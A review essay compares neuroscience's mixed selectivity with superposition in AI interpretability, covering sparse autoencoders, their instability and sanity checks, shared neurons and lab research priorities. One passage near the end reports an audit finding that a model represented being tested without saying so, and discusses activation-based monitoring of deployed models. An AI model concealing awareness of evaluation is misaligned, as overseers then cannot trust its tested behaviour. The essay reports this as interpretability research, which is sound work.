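The features therefore don't interfere with each other, and two weighted sums recover them exactly:

f₁ = 0.71A + 0.71B

f₂ = −0.71A + 0.71B

When both features are active, for example, A is 0 and B is 1.41, so each sum gives 1. Shi and colleagues use a rotation like this to show that polysemantic responses can depend entirely on the choice of axes. A rotation leaves the angles between feature directions unchanged, so their overlap doesn't depend on that choice. This example also has only as many features as neurons, so it is not superposition. The rotation doesn't bring the benefit that neuroscientists attribute to nonlinear mixing either, because the four points are still the corners of a flat square and a linear readout still cannot solve the exclusive-or problem.

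A code with one cell per condition also shows that mixed selectivity and superposition differ. Its dimensionality is as high as possible, but only one neuron is active at a time, and each is easy to label. In the mouse example, a neuroscientist who describes the trials by fruit and smell would find nonlinear mixed selectivity, because each neuron responds to a combination of the two. An interpretability researcher who treats the four pairs of fruit and smell as features would find four monosemantic neurons and no superposition.

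Superposition can also lower dimensionality. When two features share a neuron by pointing in opposite directions, all four combinations of the features being present or absent lie on a line, although the features vary along two axes.

### What mixing costs

The two theories also lead to different questions about what a code is for. Natural scenes usually contain several objects. When a monkey sees two or three objects together, many neurons in its inferior temporal cortex respond with roughly the average of their responses to each object alone. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, calculated how well a decoder could recover the separate stimuli from such averages.

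Their model has two groups of neurons. In one group, the response to the first stimulus has weight w and the response to the second has weight 1 − w. In the other group, the weights are the other way round. There is no mixing if w is 1, and complete mixing if w is 0.5. Orhan and Ma illustrate the problem with a simpler version that has one neuron per group:

r₁ = ws₁ + (1 − w)s₂ + noise

r₂ = (1 − w)s₁ + ws₂ + noise

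Solving these equations gives an estimate of the first stimulus:

(wr₁ − (1 − w)r₂) / (2w − 1)

If the noise in the two neurons is independent and has variance σ², the variance of this estimate is

σ²(w² + (1 − w)²) / (2w − 1)²

| Weight w | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | σ² |
| 0.8 | 1.9σ² |
| 0.6 | 13σ² |
| 0.5 | No estimate is possible |

As w approaches 0.5, the two neurons become more alike and noise obscures the difference between them. At 0.5 they carry the same average, so no decoder can separate the stimuli.

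The full model, with thousands of neurons and bell-shaped tuning curves, gave similar results. More mixing made the estimates worse, by several orders of magnitude for some pairs of similar stimuli. The population's total activity stayed the same, so a loss of spikes cannot explain this. Going from no mixing to complete mixing harmed the estimates more than either halving the neurons' responses or doubling the variance of their noise. Giving each neuron slightly different weights undid part of the damage.

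But mixing is not always harmful. Orhan and Ma showed that two neurons with independent noise and a fixed total sensitivity do best when their weights form perpendicular directions of equal length. The rotated code meets this condition, and its estimates are as precise as those of the unmixed code. However, it needs a negative weight, and Orhan and Ma's averaging model allows only weights of zero or more, to match recordings from the cortex. Without negative weights, the two directions can be perpendicular only if each neuron responds to a single stimulus. If the neurons' noise has a correlation of 0.3, the best angle between the directions is about 81 degrees, so at least one neuron has to mix the stimuli.

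These results are compatible with the benefits of mixed selectivity, partly because the tasks differ. In the two-neuron model, adding the two responses gives s₁ + s₂ plus noise, whatever the value of w. An animal that needs only the total therefore loses nothing from mixing, even when it can no longer recover either stimulus. According to Shi and colleagues, Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that depend on a function of several stimuli, but Shi and colleagues note that this is an interpretation rather than a result. The two-neuron model supports it only in part, because mixing neither harms nor improves the estimate of the total.

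The kind of mixing also matters. Averaging brings the population's responses to similar stimuli closer together, while the nonlinear mixing that Johnston and colleagues studied moves them further apart. This separation reduces errors even when the aim is to identify each stimulus.

Superposition depends on the task in a similar way. Two features with opposite directions on one neuron cancel when both are active, so a decoder cannot recover them. But suppose the features are a strawberry and a strawberry smell, and the mouse only needs to know whether fruit and smell match. It can tell from the neuron's activity, which is 0 when both or neither are present and 1 or −1 when only one is.

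Orhan and Ma's calculations are not a general argument against superposition, though. Both stimuli are always present in their model, and Shi and colleagues note that it covers only unbiased and linear decoders. In the toy models of superposition, features are rarely active together and the decoder is nonlinear.

### The case for a single account

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt and colleagues pair "mixed selectivity" with "polysemanticity" and propose one framework for brains and artificial networks. They argue that networks represent features of the world linearly, that sparse coding can recover these features from the networks' activity, and that tests of human understanding can show whether the recovery succeeded. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues published a version of the argument in 2026 as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*.

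The breadth of their claim depends on what they mean by superposition. They start from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition, in which the representation of two things together is the sum of their separate representations. Both the rotated code and the original code, with one neuron per feature, fit this definition. Klindt and colleagues therefore exclude both by adding that some of the directions must not be perpendicular to each other. Under their 2025 definition, a network can still be in superposition when it has fewer features than neurons. The 2026 abstract makes the stronger claim that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

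Their most direct evidence from brains comes from an earlier study. In 2023, Klindt and colleagues applied the clustering method they had used on an image network to three sets of brain data. One set contained the responses of 449 recording sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex to 1,379 images of faces and other objects. Some of the resulting directions responded most to faces, others to keyboard keys, round objects or written characters. As in the artificial network, the directions were easier to interpret than single sites. The same was true of 159 neurons in a face-selective area, and of brain scans from eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs. In the scans, the directions also carried over from one person or session to another better than single measurements did.

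This is good evidence that the axes of single neurons are not always the best ones for describing a population, but weak evidence for superposition in particular. A population that had merely rotated its features would give the same result, since the feature directions would be easier to interpret than the neurons. In the artificial network's 256-neuron layer, 128 directions scored about as well as 512, so the improvement did not depend on having more directions than neurons. Untrained networks also showed a gap between directions and neurons, so some of the effect may come from the images or the network's structure rather than from learning. The brain scans are weaker evidence still, because each measurement combines many neurons and would look mixed even if every neuron had a single meaning.

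Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work out a consequence that would matter to neuroscientists if brains do use superposition. Researchers often compare a brain with an artificial network by showing both the same stimuli. One common method measures how similar the responses to each pair of stimuli are in each system, and then correlates the two sets of similarities. If two systems have m neurons each and represent the same n features along unrelated random directions, the expected score is approximately

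m / (m + n)

Two systems with 100 neurons each and the same 1,000 features score only about 0.09. Two systems with 500 neurons and 1,000 features each, but only half of their features in common, score ½ × 500/1,500, or about 0.17. The second pair scores higher, despite having less in common, because it compresses its features less. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. A low score between a brain and a network might therefore reflect differences in how they arrange their features rather than in which features they have.

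They then recovered the features with sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders trained with the true feature values gave a nearly perfect match if the features were sparse enough, and those trained only on the activity recovered most of the match. In pairs of trained vision models, whose true features are unknown, sparse codes usually scored higher than raw activity. But Liu and colleagues trained those autoencoders partly to rebuild each model's activity from the other's, which is close to what the score measures, so the higher scores are less impressive than they sound.

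Applying the theory to brains requires two further assumptions, that brains use superposition and that different brains arrange their features differently. Liu and colleagues support the first by citing reports of mixed selectivity, including Rigotti and colleagues' work. But mixed selectivity can occur without superposition, as the rotation shows. They acknowledge evidence against the second, since the tuning of some visual neurons, from V1 cells to face cells, is strikingly similar across individuals and species. They leave open whether their results extend to brain recordings.

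### Sparse codes and brain recordings

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained sparse autoencoders on artificial vision networks. Linear regressions generally matched the networks to brain data better when they used the autoencoders' sparse codes instead of the original neurons. Longon and colleagues conclude that superposition had hidden part of the similarity between the networks and the brain. But the match may also have improved simply because the sparse codes gave the regressions a larger, nonlinear set of predictors.

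Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, studied brain scans of people listening to stories. Researchers often predict such scans from the lists of numbers a language model assigns to words, but these numbers mix many meanings, so it is hard to tell which one a brain region responds to. Zeng and Gallant converted the lists into sparse codes in which each number stands for a recognisable concept. Their predictions were as accurate as ordinary models', and they could separate overlapping brain maps for time, space and number. Klindt and colleagues describe a similar result from 2012, when Brian Murphy and others found that sparse word representations predicted brain scans about as well as dense ones. The sparse representations scored 92 per cent on a test of how easily people could interpret them, compared with 46 per cent for the dense ones.

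In all this work, the sparse codes describe the artificial model or the words, not the brain's neurons. They make the model a better tool for studying the brain, but they do not show that the brain itself uses superposition. To show that, researchers would need to find sparse features in the neural recordings, as Klindt and colleagues tried to do with clustering. The small amount of neural data is a serious obstacle. Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on 8 billion recorded activations from a network with 512 neurons, whereas the macaque recordings covered 1,379 images.

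### What interpretability borrowed from neuroscience

Sparse autoencoders descend partly from vision science. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) traces sparse coding research to 1996 work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. They trained a model to rebuild small patches of natural photographs from a few active elements, and the trained elements resembled the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel had found in V1. The usual sparse coding objective has the same two terms as a sparse autoencoder's, but neural activity plays a different role in each method. Olshausen and Field used image patches as data, and the activity of their model's neurons was the sparse code. In interpretability, the neurons' activity is the data, and the sparse code consists of the values of features that researchers hope to find underlying that activity.

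The two fields have therefore taken different approaches. Olshausen and Field's model neurons fit Barlow's view of a few active neurons, each with its own trigger feature. Sparse autoencoders give interpretability researchers a similar code, with learned units in place of neurons, which they again try to label one by one. Many neuroscientists who study populations have given up looking for units they can label individually and describe the geometry of the whole population instead.

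Other parts of the method came from mathematics. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how AI safety researchers adopted dictionary learning and compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Shi and colleagues note that Sanjeev Arora and others used sparse coding to separate the senses of ambiguous words in 2018, four years before the toy models of superposition. In their paper on those toy models, Elhage and colleagues discussed neuroscientists' theories of local and distributed codes. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) calls superposition in visual data a founding observation of computational neuroscience under another name.

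An online article, *Towards a Unified Interpretability of Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, describes the histories of the two fields as convergent evolution and says that many methods in each remain unknown in the other. Convergent evolution describes the fields' observations better than their methods. Researchers found neurons with several unrelated meanings by examining artificial networks directly, and they would probably have found them without knowing anything about the prefrontal cortex. But Morcos and colleagues took their measure of selectivity from neuroscience and compared their results with Rigotti's, and sparse coding came from vision science long before anyone applied it to chatbots. The design of image networks also drew on Hubel and Wiesel's account of vision, so even the networks are not fully independent of the brain. The agreement between the fields is therefore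 good evidence that studying single neurons can mislead researchers in very different systems, but much weaker evidence that sparse features are the right replacement, because interpretability researchers inherited that idea from neuroscience.

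## Has the move to feature directions held up?

Directions in activation space remain a useful way to read and change what a language model represents. The hope that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would list the features a model actually uses has held up less well. The units an SAE finds depend on its size, its sparsity penalty and its random starting weights, and several common tests barely distinguish them from units with nearly random directions. Some researchers have also returned to single neurons, which look easier to interpret in recent models than they did in 2023.

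### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often has several narrow units where a smaller one has a single broad unit, which is called feature splitting. The extra units may describe the model in finer detail, but they may also just lower the training loss. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Makelov and others (2025) that isolates the second possibility. The artificial data formed two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so it had only two features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 directions, 500 times the number of features, still had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two.

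Makelov and others also found splitting in a real model, GPT-2 small. At least ten units together represented a distinction with only two possible values, and each was active on a small set of prompts that had nothing obvious in common.

In absorption, a unit for a general feature is inactive whenever a more specific unit is active. Suppose that "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions, w₁ and w₂, so the activity is w₁ for "sun" and w₁ + w₂ for "short". A faithful SAE has one unit for each direction. An absorbing SAE has the same first unit, but its second unit points halfway between w₁ and w₂.

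| Word | Faithful SAE: S unit, "short" unit | Absorbing SAE: S unit, "short" unit |
|---|---|---|
| sun | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| short | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both SAEs rebuild the activity perfectly. But for "short" the values add up to 2 in the faithful SAE and 1.41 in the absorbing one, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption. In the absorbing SAE, the S unit is active for words that begin with S, except "short", and its strongest examples would not show the exception.

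Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and others (2025) found this exception in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One unit detected words that begin with S well but did not activate on "short", where a unit for that word activated instead. Removing the "short" unit lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the wrong letters, by more than 6. Removing any other unit changed it by less than 0.5. In some SAEs the average absorption rate reached about 35 per cent, although the tests covered only first-letter spelling.

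The two features in the table are perpendicular, so absorption can occur without superposition. Absorption is evidence against the SAE's units, not against the idea that networks superpose features. Researchers also can't avoid these problems just by choosing the right size of SAE. An SAE with too few units tends to merge features that often occur together, and one with more units may split or absorb them.

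### Different features from the same data

If SAEs discover a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activity should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the units of the two SAEs as closely as possible and compared each pair's directions and the weights that compute their activations. A pair counted as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 on both comparisons. In an SAE with 131,000 units trained on activity from the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the units were shared.

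Many of the others still looked meaningful. In a smaller model, one SAE had a unit that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of the unit predicted its activity well. The closest unit in the second SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A researcher who used only one of the two SAEs would have had a plausible but incomplete list of features.

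The problem is less severe in some settings. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agreed more when they were smaller, were trained for longer, or used the older penalty on total activity instead of TopK. Shi and colleagues cite two SAEs with 3,072 units each, where 94 per cent of the first SAE's units had a close match in the second.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average a unit reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most units reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable units were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them still did less damage to the model's predictions. Descriptions of the unstable units more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

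The unstable directions did not recur, but the region of activation space they covered largely did. Suppose two runs find the same four-dimensional region. The first run's directions are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and the second run's are (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every direction from one run has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction from the other, so none of them match, even though both sets cover the same region.

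This is a new form of the old problem with neurons, since the same activity can look quite different along different axes. But the result is weaker than the example, because the unstable directions in GPT-2 spread over roughly 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, and two regions that large would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence with a classifier. They trained it to tell stable from unstable directions in one run, and it worked about as well on another run.

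### Nearly random directions

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw patterns in the top examples for random directions as often as in those for neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. They gave each SAE 3,200 units, the same as the number of features. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, while another design found three of the 3,200.

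Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with controls. In the most successful control, each direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, while the rest of the SAE trained normally. The table shows how close the controls came to ordinary SAEs on four standard tests, mostly in Gemma-2-2B.

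| Test | Trained SAE | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a written description which passages activate a unit | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept, such as sentiment, from one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a thing without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, for example, a successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

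The controls are only partly random, because training can still change their directions. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting value. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can align a direction with a feature much better than chance would. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, one SAE still matched the trained score on the concept test. But fixed directions explained only 58 per cent of the variance and scored about 0.6 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained ones.

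Harder tests also separate trained SAEs from controls. Shi and colleagues describe one by Karvonen and others (2024), who trained SAEs on networks that predict chess moves and checked whether the SAEs' units revealed the known positions of the pieces. The best SAEs scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a network with random weights. Makelov and others found that SAEs with fixed random directions were much worse than trained ones at controlling which name GPT-2 small used to complete a sentence.

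Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence supports that reading. A high score for written descriptions is now weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's features, just as a coherent set of top examples was weak evidence about a neuron.

### SAEs against simple probes

On practical tasks, the main competitor to SAEs is the linear probe, which researchers train on labelled examples of one concept. In the chess networks, linear probes scored 0.98 and the best SAEs scored 0.85 on the same test.

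Shi and colleagues review two larger comparisons from 2025. Wu and others tested detectors for 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Linear probes did better than SAE units, and so did an even simpler method, which uses the difference between the average activity with the concept and the average without it as a direction. Asking for a concept in the prompt worked best for making a model write about it.

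Kantamneni and others tested probes built on SAE units in four conditions where an SAE might have an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. In each condition, these probes did better on some datasets but worse on average than logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. Adding SAE units to a collection of other methods did not consistently help either.

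These results count against SAEs as detectors but not against feature directions, since a linear probe also uses a direction. Both comparisons tested only concepts that someone had named in advance. An SAE can also suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, and neither comparison measured how useful that is.

### Features that curve

Some features may not be single directions. In 2025, Engels and others described how language models represent days and months on circles, which would suit calculations about dates. Moving three days on from Monday, for example, would be a turn of three-sevenths of a circle. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers found that copying only the activity within the circle from one prompt to another reproduced most of the effect of copying the whole layer's activity.

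That shows the circle carries the information, but not that the model rotates anything. GPT-2 small also has clean circles, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. Prieto and others (2026) offer a different explanation, in which each month has its own direction and the circle results from superposition. They produced a similar circle by compressing twelve separate one-dimensional features whose values were correlated. Both explanations predict a circle, so observing one does not show which is right.

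A 2026 report by Wes Gurnee and others describes a curve with a clearer role. A language model represents the number of characters along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions, and it manipulates this curve to do a counting task. An SAE splits such a curve into stretches, with different units active along each.

Bhalla and others (2026) found the same tendency for other concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, across five SAE designs. The units had tuning curves. When the concept was years, most of the SAEs had some units that preferred particular decades and others that preferred particular final digits. Studying these units one at a time is like recording from a single V1 cell. A researcher would learn that a unit prefers the 1980s, but not that the model arranges years along a curve. To find the curve, the researcher has to work out which units belong together. In the cases Bhalla and others tested,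 statistics on which units are active together identified these groups better than the similarity of the units' directions did.

### Neurons shared between models

Meanwhile, evidence that some neurons are meaningful has grown. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for "Rosetta neurons", which recur in separately trained models. They ran the same 10 million pieces of text through two language models and correlated the activity of every neuron in one with that of every neuron in the other. Two neurons counted as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. For vision models, they used 50,000 images.

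The number of shared neurons, R, grew with the total number of neurons, N, as

R = cNᵃ

where c is a constant and the exponent *a* was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision models. The language models had between 40,000 and 2 million neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, this fifty-fold increase multiplies the number of shared neurons by about ten, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

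As models grew, the shared neurons became more selective and closer to monosemantic, while the other neurons stayed less selective. The shared neurons also became more specialised, particularly in code and mathematics. Dravid and colleagues used them to pick out text from one area of programming. Further training on this text worked as well as training on correctly labelled text.

They explain the pattern as competition for neurons. The features that most improve a model's predictions get a neuron each, and these tend to be the same features in independent models. Less important features share neurons, in combinations that differ between models. This explanation fits the data, but it assumes superposition and so can't be evidence for it. The method is also more likely to pick out neurons with one clear meaning, because a neuron with an unusual mixture of meanings is unlikely to have a counterpart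 in another model. The result is compatible with the case for feature directions because it leaves a growing majority of neurons without a match. The cortex is similar, with some specialised neurons among many mixed ones.

### The case for returning to neurons

Two recent works from Goodfire, an interpretability company, go further. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of its neurons' activations to zero on each input, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced what drove each neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used them, and grouped the activations by role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, responded to Colorado and, in a rare second role,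 to tornadoes.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by experimenting on it. Using the description alone, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether neurons' weak activations matter, and in their model most apparently do not. This answers part of the old objection to reading neurons by their strongest activations. In the invented example of the lyrics neuron, weak activations on recipes made up most of the neuron's total activity. However, a small rise in average loss can hide a large effect on rare kinds of text, as it did for the French neuron. It is also much easier to distinguish passages that strongly activate a neuron from random text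 than from passages on a similar subject.

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. If the network had stored the car there, one would expect a later neuron to read it back out, but he reports that none does. He blames the confusing neurons in the last layers on faults in the network's design. When he improved the design without changing the network's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer.

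He thinks most of the remaining polysemantic neurons grew step by step from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In early audits of another language model, Qwen3-32B, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases and estimates that about 90 per cent of these cases have one main function.

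These estimates depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. The "iy" neuron has a single history, but a researcher who examined it only after training could reasonably say that it has several meanings. The evidence from InceptionV1 is stronger because he changed the design and the neurons became easier to interpret. This shows that at least some polysemantic neurons had a cause other than a shortage of neurons, but it doesn't rule out superposition in large language models.

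In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe neurons as polysemantic. They also identify a problem that even a perfect list of features would not solve. Features influence one another through a running total with few dimensions, so the connections between features overlap as well. Two features that never occur together may therefore seem strongly connected, although the connection does nothing useful. To trace a computation, researchers would have to identify these accidental connections and set them aside.

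### One word, several meanings

Some neurons look polysemantic because of the words that researchers test them with. A neuron that is active for both "river bank" and "savings bank" may seem to combine two unrelated ideas, when it simply detects the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this happens. They took 407 words with several meanings and compared neurons' activity on pairs of sentences, in which the word and the meaning could each be the same or different. From the average overlap in each case they calculated

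(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

A positive score means that sharing a word makes the activity more similar than sharing a meaning does. The score was positive in all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the later layers depended less on the word itself.

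A standard measure had flagged some neurons as polysemantic. When one of these neurons was active for two test inputs, both inputs contained the same word about 57 per cent of the time. But the test inputs all contained words with several meanings, so the figure would be lower for ordinary text. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure for shared words, they reclassified only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2. They consider this a conservative estimate because they corrected for only the 50 clearest word detectors per word. Shared words therefore explain some apparent polysemanticity, but there is little evidence so far that they explain most of it.

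SAEs do not remove the problem. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the SAE units active for these words did not distinguish their meanings, and quadrupling the number of units made almost no difference. One unit, automatically labelled as responding to adjectives and adverbs that describe sound or scale, was active on nearly half of all inputs and responded similarly to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Its label was plainly wrong, but a unit that detects the word "bank" whichever meaning it has may accurately describe what an early layer represents.

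### What the laboratories do now

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to list all of a model's features. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on AI safety, with practical tests of progress. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

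Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. Models have also misbehaved in ways that call for investigating what was happening inside them. But he reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Earlier results from Anthropic had shown how far away it was. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which diagrams of the connections between features gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

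Researchers still use directions, but they now choose some of them by their effects rather than by how well they rebuild the model's activity. Anthropic's Jacobian lens assigns a direction to each word in a model's vocabulary, based on how changes in activity affect the model's chance of producing that word now or later. For a typical concept, a few of these directions capture only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in activity. Yet when researchers swapped the part these directions capture for that of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped everything else instead. An SAE trained to explain as much variance as possible could easily miss such a small but influential part. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026, *Circuits Updates*) presented an improved version of the lens that still reads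 each layer with a single linear map.

Another tool uses sentences in place of an SAE's list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a layer's activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

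These checks are needed because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activity into text as the basis for monitoring deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

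## Does correcting a founding concept strengthen a field?

Correcting a founding concept can strengthen a field, but the correction alone is weak evidence that it has, because researchers also revise central concepts in fields that later collapse. Better evidence comes from whether the earlier results still hold, whether the new account explains the earlier mistake, and whether it has led to predictions that could have failed. Neuroscience's move from single neurons to populations has done fairly well by these standards. Interpretability's move to feature directions has a mixed record, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the weakest part of it.

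The hopeful argument goes like this:

1. Neuroscientists gave up the single neuron as their general unit of explanation.
2. They explained and predicted more afterwards.
3. Interpretability researchers have made the same kind of change.
4. So their change is a sign that the field is maturing, not failing.

Even if the three premises are true, they at best make the conclusion more likely, since two fields can make the same change and fare differently.

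### Did neuroscientists give up the single neuron?

Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) explain in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* why no single label fitted individual neurons in the motor cortex. Their firing matched broad properties of a movement, such as its path and speed, but also detailed ones, such as muscle force, and these matches changed over time. Many researchers now describe the motor cortex as a dynamical system, in which the population's joint activity changes over time in a way that produces the movement.

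Neuroscientists gave up the single neuron only as their general unit. They still map the preferred angles of V1 cells, and Vaccari and colleagues insist that nobody can study populations without also studying the neurons in them. Stefano Fusi told the Zuckerman Institute that neuroscientists spent decades looking at one neuron at a time and discarding those they could not understand. Those discarded neurons, which showed no clear preference, are now often the main subject of analysis.

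The premise therefore holds in a modest form. Neuroscientists no longer assume that the neuron is the right unit, but it sometimes is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends that interpretability researchers likewise treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis. They should check whether the rest of the population can perform the same function as a selective neuron they have found, or whether a few neurons would be enough when they have found a pattern across a population.

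### Did they explain and predict more afterwards?

The most practical gains are in brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a machine. In 2021 Francis Willett and his colleagues reported that a man with a paralysed hand had produced text at 90 characters a minute by trying to write by hand. Electrodes recorded activity in his motor cortex, and an artificial neural network identified the letters with about 94 per cent accuracy. The researchers counted spikes on each electrode without working out which neurons had produced them, so they did not need to know what any neuron stood for.

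The population view deserves only part of the credit for these interfaces. Early ones used the population vector, which researchers build from the tuning of individual neurons, and later ones benefited from better electrodes and machine learning. Successful decoding also doesn't show that the brain uses the decoded information. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

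Patrick Sadtler and his colleagues provided better evidence in 2014, because they tested a prediction about how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate, anywhere from 10 to 40 spikes a second. Their sum ranges from 20 to 80, but their difference is always zero. An animal could soon learn to control a cursor that follows the sum, even if the cursor's direction were reversed. It could not move a cursor that follows the difference until it learned to make the two neurons fire at different rates. Someone who knew only the range of each neuron would wrongly expect the difference to vary from −30 to 30.

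Sadtler and his colleagues let monkeys move a cursor with the activity of dozens of motor cortex neurons. This activity varied mostly along about ten axes. The researchers then changed how it controlled the cursor. The monkeys generally adapted within hours if the new rule needed only patterns along the usual axes, but they did much worse if it needed patterns outside them.

Researchers have also explained things they could not have learned by labelling neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes a 2016 experiment on a part of the mouse cortex that prepares movements. While a mouse waited to move, activity on both sides of the brain predicted what it would do. Briefly silencing one side disrupted the activity there, but it quickly recovered. When the researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side can apparently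 maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

### What neuroscientists' methods missed in a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, raised a serious doubt about how much neuroscience's standard methods explain. They tested whether these methods would reveal anything about how the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, works. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers, and repeats.

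"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" simulated all 3,510 of a chip's transistors, which are tiny switches, as it started up three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Each transistor does a small part of a simple operation, such as addition, which one game may need at that moment and another may not. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

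They also counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared the spike rates with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors had clear tuning curves, but none of the five they presented as examples was directly involved in setting the brightness.

These results support the case against single units, but a method for whole populations did not do much better. Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activity of transistor i at time t as

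xᵢ(t) ≈ wᵢ₁s₁(t) + wᵢ₂s₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆s₆(t)

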